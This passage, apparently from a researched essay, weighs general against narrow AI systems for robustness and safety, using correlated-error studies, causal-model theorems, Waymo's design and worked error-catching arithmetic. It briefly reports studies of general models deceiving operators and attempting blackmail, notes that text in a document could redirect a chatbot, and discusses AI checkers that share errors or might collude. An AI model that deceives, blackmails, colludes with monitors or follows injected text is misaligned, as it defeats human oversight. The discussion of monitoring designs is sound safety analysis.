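Real models fall between these extremes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten possible answers, the average for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

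When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or shared a basic design. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even when their makers and designs were different, so replacing weak models with strong ones may reduce the variety of mistakes as well as their number. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because good models could agree on wrong answers that are nearly right. The measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together.

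A simulation of hiring comes closer to measuring joint failure. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés for 30 jobs, and let each simulated firm interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen independently and at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%. If all the firms had used the same model for the same job, it would have been 75%. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and good screening programs should all reject them, so not all of these rejections are mistakes.

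Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that sharing an algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for each user alone. When firms use different imperfect rankings, one may hire a good applicant whom another overlooked, but firms that share a ranking all overlook the same person. Group decisions can worsen in this way even without a shift or shock.

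The hiring simulation partly supports this. When every firm used the same randomly chosen model, the best applicants were less likely to be hired than when firms used different models. But firms did best when they all used recent models, whose errors were more alike but also fewer, so greater accuracy can outweigh the harm from shared errors. Applicants who got a job also did better when all the firms shared one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose the firm they liked most.

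Correlated errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated less accurate models, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it themselves. The effect was often stronger for models from the grader's own company. A hospital that uses one general model to check another's diagnoses may therefore catch fewer mistakes than the models' separate error rates suggest.

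Narrow systems can have the same problems. A small program that controls a factory's emergency stop has no general skills, but its failure can kill people, and if a thousand factories install it, they all share its faults. Different narrow systems can also fail alike. A strategy developed against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, also beat other superhuman Go programs. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied whether systems built from the same components, such as training data or an underlying model, tend to produce the same outcomes for the same people. Specialists often share such components. Two tumour detectors from different companies may miss the same rare cancer if both companies trained them on the same public slides.

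The main difference is that a flaw in a general model could affect hospitals, banks and employers at the same time, while a flaw in a widely used tumour detector affects hospitals. The multiple-choice tests and hiring simulation don't measure how much of the flaw each service would inherit, which depends on how the service has adapted the model and what checks surround it.

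## Is robustness a reason to prefer general models over narrow designs?

The safety case for general models can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. The world presents cases that nobody foresaw.
2. Narrow systems fail on those cases.
3. Broad knowledge reduces the failures.
4. Fewer failures mean more safety.
5. Therefore, general models are safer than narrow ones.

Each premise holds for only some systems. Even where all four hold, they only support giving a system broad knowledge. The conclusion also assumes that a system with broad knowledge must have broad tasks and powers, but some working systems combine broad knowledge with narrow tasks and powers.

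### The long tail

Driving is the usual example of a task full of unforeseen cases. *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts it with chess, a closed world where no unexpected pieces appear and computers eventually beat every human by searching through enough moves. Driving takes place in an open world, where a car may meet a blizzard, a tumbleweed or a sheet of styrofoam. People deal with these with abilities unrelated to driving. Brooks, a roboticist, argues that a system without such abilities would need training on every one of a million rare events.

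A rough calculation shows why collecting more driving data might not be enough. Suppose there are a million kinds of odd event and each happens once in a billion miles. A car then meets one of them every 1,000 miles on average. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had recorded more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. The chance that any particular kind of event occurred at least once in that distance is

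1 − e^(−170/1,000) ≈ 16%

so about 84% of the kinds would be missing from the data. The real problem is probably milder, because experience with a cardboard box helps with a sheet of styrofoam.

A narrow system can also avoid harm in a situation it can't interpret, if it detects that something is unusual and stops or signals for help. Brooks points out that most successful AI products have a person in the loop. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner picks it up when it gets stuck, and remote staff helped San Francisco's driverless cars every couple of minutes. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks calls the rate of human intervention the key metric for self-driving cars.

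Stopping has its own risks, though. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights and stranded much of Waymo's fleet, and the stopped cars blocked junctions. Hundreds of cars stopping at once could hold up ambulances.

Brooks's account of the long tail supports the first two premises, but he concludes that developers should put "boxes" around AI systems and control where they are used, because the special cases otherwise take decades to find and fix. This advice rests partly on a low opinion of language models, which have since improved a great deal. A general model may now supply some of the common sense that Brooks thought only people could supply.

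### Where broad knowledge helps

The robustness section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes pretraining as a particularly promising approach. Pretraining had improved accuracy in general on data that differs from the training data, whereas many other techniques help with only a narrow type of shift. Later experiments mostly support this, including the simulated tests of adapted robot policies.

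The same section named two problems that pretraining may not solve. One is spurious correlation, such as when a classifier recognises kettles by their steel sheen, and later experiments supported this concern. The other is change over time, since even the most varied training data can't include a road sign that a city introduces next year. Broad pretraining also gives almost no protection against deliberate attacks. The claim that broad knowledge reduces failures is therefore well supported for many natural shifts but poorly supported elsewhere.

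### What a robust agent has to know

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to cope with a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which things affect which others, and how strongly. An agent can use it to predict what will happen after someone changes one of them, which it couldn't do from a list of correlations.

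They measure how well an agent copes by its regret, the difference between the average score of the best possible decisions and that of the agent's own:

δ = E[score of the best policy] − E[score of the agent's policy]

If an agent has zero regret after every shift in a certain large class, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model exactly. If its regret is at most a small δ, its decisions determine an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to δ.

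The proof finds the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a hospital program is meant to flag patients whose condition will get worse. It gains a point for flagging a patient who does get worse, loses a point for flagging one who doesn't, and scores zero for not flagging a patient. It should therefore flag a patient when the chance of getting worse is above 50%.

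Now imagine changing the ward so that each patient has a probability q of being given a certain infection, and otherwise receives a perfect cure. If the infection makes a share p of patients worse, the overall chance is q · p. The program is told q but has no other information about the patient. If it starts raising flags when q passes 0.625, then

p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

The program's decisions show that the infection makes 80% of patients worse. If the infection merely tended to occur in patients who were already getting worse, giving it to everyone would leave the share who get worse at its usual 20%, and a good program would never raise a flag. By asking many such questions, Richens and Everitt can recover the whole network of causes.

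The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must do well after changes to any variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe, and after random mixtures of such changes.
- The agent's decision must not affect the events that determine its score. This fits diagnosis and image classification but excludes a robot that moves the objects it is judged on.
- The best decision must depend on the conditions, since otherwise the agent could ignore them.
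- The result holds for almost all environments, with exceptions where the probabilities happen to balance exactly.

Richens and Everitt expect that the condition on the agent's decision can be relaxed. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, reaches the same result "even under mediation", meaning when the agent's actions do affect the outcome. The theorem doesn't cover some shifts, such as the appearance of a kind of thing that wasn't among the environment's variables.

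The theorem gives only limited support to general models, because the causal model has to cover only the things that affect the agent's score. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a new treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge, but it wouldn't need to know tax law. How broad the knowledge must be depends on the task. Driving requires broader knowledge than reading stained tissue slides, because almost anything can end up on a road and few things affect how a slide looks.

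The theorem also doesn't show that broad training produces a causal model. Correlations alone usually can't establish which of two things causes the other, and no agent can learn a causal structure that its training data don't determine. Even a very large collection of text and images could lack the evidence needed to learn the causal structure at a particular hospital.

They also show that a causal model of an environment is enough to work out good decisions for any goal in that environment. An agent that is robust in the theorem's sense has therefore learned what it would need to pursue a different, harmful goal there. This is a problem for anyone who treats robustness as a kind of safety, because agents can keep their skills under new conditions but pursue the wrong goal.

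### Many tasks or many conditions

Being able to do many tasks is different from coping with changed conditions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that can pursue many goals in one fixed environment. They proved that such an agent must have learned to predict what its actions will do. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, the agent's behaviour determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

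√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is now its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 11 percentage points for goals of 51 steps and at most 5.6 for goals of 201 steps.

However, this knowledge is not enough for robustness. In a boiler, for example, the temperature and the gauge reading rise together. An agent that knows how each burner setting changes both can control the boiler perfectly without knowing that the heat moves the gauge. If the gauge later sticks, the agent may not know that the water is still getting hotter. Richens and colleagues show that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. A model that can do many tasks may therefore be no more robust on any of them than a narrow one.

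They also found that an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need to learn to predict its environment at all. Limiting how far ahead a system plans is thus another way to keep it narrow, since it reduces both what the system can do and what it has to know.

### The case for narrow tools

Supporters of narrow systems mostly accept that such systems can be brittle. They argue that people can test, restrict and take over from them more easily, and that these systems have less power to do harm.

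In *Chatbots are a waste of AI's real potential* (2025), Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, urges companies to concentrate on specialised tools, arguing that these are often more effective. He also argues that they are safer, in a New York Times passage quoted in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* (2025). Studies have found general models deceiving their operators and attempting blackmail, but AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's driving system "won't misbehave that way because their operating parameters are much narrower".

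This argument is convincing for blackmail, since a protein predictor can't send anyone a threat. But it doesn't show that a narrow system is safe at its own job, because a driving system can kill someone without deceiving anybody.

Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for powerful tools that people control and against AI that combines autonomy, generality and greater-than-human intelligence. Aguirre objects mainly to the combination. The essay's website lists three of the least problematic kinds of system: an auction bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable; a small language model, which is general but neither autonomous nor very capable; and AlphaGo, which is extremely good at one board game and easy to control. On this view, a general model is acceptable if it is weak or can't act by itself, so the case for these tools is only partly a case against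 generality.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, recommends that public agencies prefer a narrow tool whenever they have the data, methods and expertise to build one. It attributes much of the safety of narrow AI to the way people build it, with a bounded task, defined data and measurable outputs. It also accepts that often no suitable narrow tool will be available.

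A simple calculation shows how much a bounded task helps with testing. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a task-specific system as one whose training data pair each input with a known right answer, so a tester can hold some of those pairs back. Suppose the system makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen test cases. The tester can then be 95% confident that its error rate is below about

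3 / n

With 30,000 cases, that is 0.01%. A general model with 1,000 different uses would need 30 million cases for the same assurance about each one, and someone would first have to list the uses and decide what counts as a right answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the conditions a language model meets also include people's goals and how they interact with it, both of which keep changing. It compares checking such a model's robustness to monitoring a changing system rather than certifying a fixed one.

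The 3/n rule holds only while new cases come from the same source as the test cases. A perfect score on 30,000 slides doesn't limit a tumour detector's error rate in a hospital that uses a different stain. The test is therefore useful only if something keeps the system within its operating range, the inputs and conditions under which it was tested. That could be a physical barrier, a check on each input or a rule about where staff may use the tool.

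Specialisation can also improve performance on familiar cases. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, argues that a system gains more by concentrating on one task than by using capacity for unrelated ones, and gives AlphaFold as an example. The argument is about performance, but it bears on safety because most cases a system meets are familiar.

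### Counting the errors that nobody catches

A system that makes more mistakes can still do less harm if people or automatic checks catch more of them. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 2% of cases are unfamiliar. A narrow tool gets 60% of these wrong, and checks catch 90% of its errors. A general model gets only 20% wrong, but checks catch just 50% of its errors. The share of all cases that end in an uncaught error is

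unfamiliar share × error rate × share of errors not caught

narrow tool: 0.02 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.12%

general model: 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.20%

In 10,000 cases, the narrow tool makes 120 errors on unfamiliar inputs and 12 get through. The general model makes 40 and 20 get through. The general model makes a third as many mistakes but causes two thirds more uncaught ones. To do better than the narrow tool, it would need checks that catch a share c of its errors such that

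0.20 × (1 − c) < 0.60 × 0.10

which means that c must be above 70%.

The result is easy to reverse. Each row of this table after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Narrow tool, uncaught | General model, uncaught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 0.20% |
| Checks catch 80% of the general model's errors | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Checks catch only 75% of the narrow tool's errors | 0.30% | 0.20% |
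| The general model gets only 10% of unfamiliar cases wrong | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 10% of all cases are unfamiliar | 0.60% | 1.00% |

More unfamiliar cases make both systems worse without changing which is better. The other three changes all put the general model ahead.

The catch rates matter most, and they depend more on the product than on whether the model is narrow or general. A timetable program's error messages make its failures obvious, but when an image classifier labels a sketched kettle a lamp, nothing in the output shows the mistake. A 90% catch rate would therefore be optimistic for many narrow tools. A general model that reliably flagged its uncertain answers could have a higher catch rate than a narrow one.

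So far, the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If an uncaught error by the general model does h times as much harm as one by the narrow tool, the general model is safer only when

c > 1 − 0.3 / h

With h = 2, checks would have to catch more than 85% of the general model's errors, and with h = 3, more than 90%. Its errors might do more harm because it has wider powers, or because many services share it and fail together. They might do less harm if the general model only displays advice while the narrow tool controls a machine, in which case h could be well below 1. At h = 0.5, the general model would be safer even with the original catch rates.

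*RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding which model should handle a request, argues that a change that barely lowers average accuracy can still be harmful if the extra errors fall on rare, severe cases. Testers should therefore report how serious errors are as well as how often they occur.

The 98% of cases that are familiar can also decide the matter. Suppose checks catch 80% of the general model's errors on unfamiliar cases, which puts it ahead by 0.04 percentage points. If it also makes one more uncaught error than the narrow tool in every 1,000 familiar cases, that adds

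0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.10 percentage points

and the narrow tool is safer overall. Specialists did better on familiar data in several of the comparisons of language and image models, so this is a realistic possibility.

### Broad knowledge with a narrow task

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) distinguishes what a system knows from what it does. His example is machine translation. Translating any text well requires knowledge of sport, chemistry, history and people's motives, but the translator still only turns text in one language into text in another. Developers train it on very large and varied collections of text, which makes it better at translating without broadening what it does.

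Google's translation systems of the time already worked partly like this. One network handled 12 language pairs with no more parameters than a network built for a single pair. Researchers found that its internal representations of sentences with the same meaning were close together, whatever language the sentences were in, which suggests the network had learned something about meaning in general.

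This answers the argument for general models. If a system copes with unforeseen cases because of its broad knowledge, developers can give it that knowledge without also giving it broad powers. Drexler proposes limiting a system's purpose, scope of action, resources and permitted side effects, and having it ask a person when it expects that people might object. He leaves open how many tasks can follow the pattern of translation, and warns that the same understanding could create enormous risks in a corporation that ran itself to maximise profit.

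It is also harder now than in 2019 to guarantee that a model will do only a narrow task. The translators that Drexler describes had learned only to translate. Today, a developer might instead tell a general chatbot to translate. The chatbot would keep its other abilities, so text in a document could prompt it to do something else. Limits in the surrounding software are more dependable than instructions, because a model without email access can't send an email, whatever it writes. But these limits can fail if they are set up incorrectly, as happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

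Waymo's cars, which Marcus uses to illustrate the safety of specialised systems, have the single task of driving but draw on broad knowledge. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a driving model with a vision-language component trained using Google's Gemini. Waymo fine-tuned this component on driving data and uses Gemini's world knowledge to help with rare situations.

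The design also makes errors easier to catch. According to Waymo, the system describes the scene as a set of objects, their properties and the layout of the road, and other software can check this description for correctness and safety while the car is moving.

Over those 170 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers in the same cities, depending on whether the count covers crashes that set off an airbag, caused any injury or caused a serious injury. These figures don't show how much the general knowledge contributed, because they measure the whole system, including its sensors, checks and remote staff, in cities that Waymo chose.

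In the invented example, suppose that giving the general model a narrow task and a fixed output format raises the catch rate to 90% and leaves its error rate on unfamiliar cases at 20%. Uncaught errors then fall to

0.02 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.04%

a third of the narrow tool's rate. Fine-tuning could make the model more brittle, but even if its error rate doubled to 40%, the result would be 0.08%, still below 0.12%.

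### A specialist with a second reader

A developer can also keep the specialist and have a general model check its work. *RADE* recommends a similar approach called "bounded specialization", in which developers define the region where they trust the smaller model, monitor for distribution shift, and pass cases outside the region to a broader model or a person. This relies on detecting unfamiliar cases, which narrow models often do badly. Having the general model check every case avoids that problem, and a person decides whenever the two models disagree.

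Take 200 unfamiliar cases, 2% of 10,000, with the same error rates as before. If the two models' errors are independent, both are wrong in

200 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 24 cases

If they give the same wrong answer in half of these, the comparison misses 12 errors. If the specialist's usual checks catch 90% of those, about 1 gets through.

In the worst case, the general model is wrong only where the specialist is, and always gives the same wrong answer. The comparison then misses 40 errors, and 4 get through. Language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, so the figure that assumes independent errors is probably too optimistic. The table compares the four designs, with all figures calculated from the invented numbers.

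| Design | Uncaught errors on unfamiliar inputs, per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Narrow tool | 12 |
| General model | 20 |
| Broadly trained model with a narrow task | 4 |
| Specialist with a general second reader | 1 to 4 |

Both combined designs do better than either model alone, but the second reader creates more work. If the models' errors are independent, they disagree on 124 of the 200 unfamiliar cases. If they also disagree on 3% of the 9,800 familiar ones, that adds 294, so people have to review about 420 of every 10,000 cases. The calculation assumes that staff always decide correctly, but most of the cases they review are familiar, and if they keep finding that the specialist was right, they may start to approve its answers without checking.

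Drexler suggests that developers keep such checks independent by using several different critics, giving each one only the information it needs, and preventing them from remembering earlier cases. These measures are meant to stop very capable systems from colluding, and different critics should also share fewer ordinary mistakes.

The choice between the two combined designs depends partly on how quickly a decision is needed. A hospital can usually wait a few minutes for a second opinion on a slide, but a car that has to brake can't. The second opinion also leaves the specialist unchanged, so its own test results remain valid. Waymo (2026) wrote that vision-language models were still too slow for real-time control and lacked sufficient spatial awareness on their own. Its cars therefore use a fast component that combines sensor data for immediate control, and leave slower reasoning about complex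 and unusual scenes to the vision-language model.
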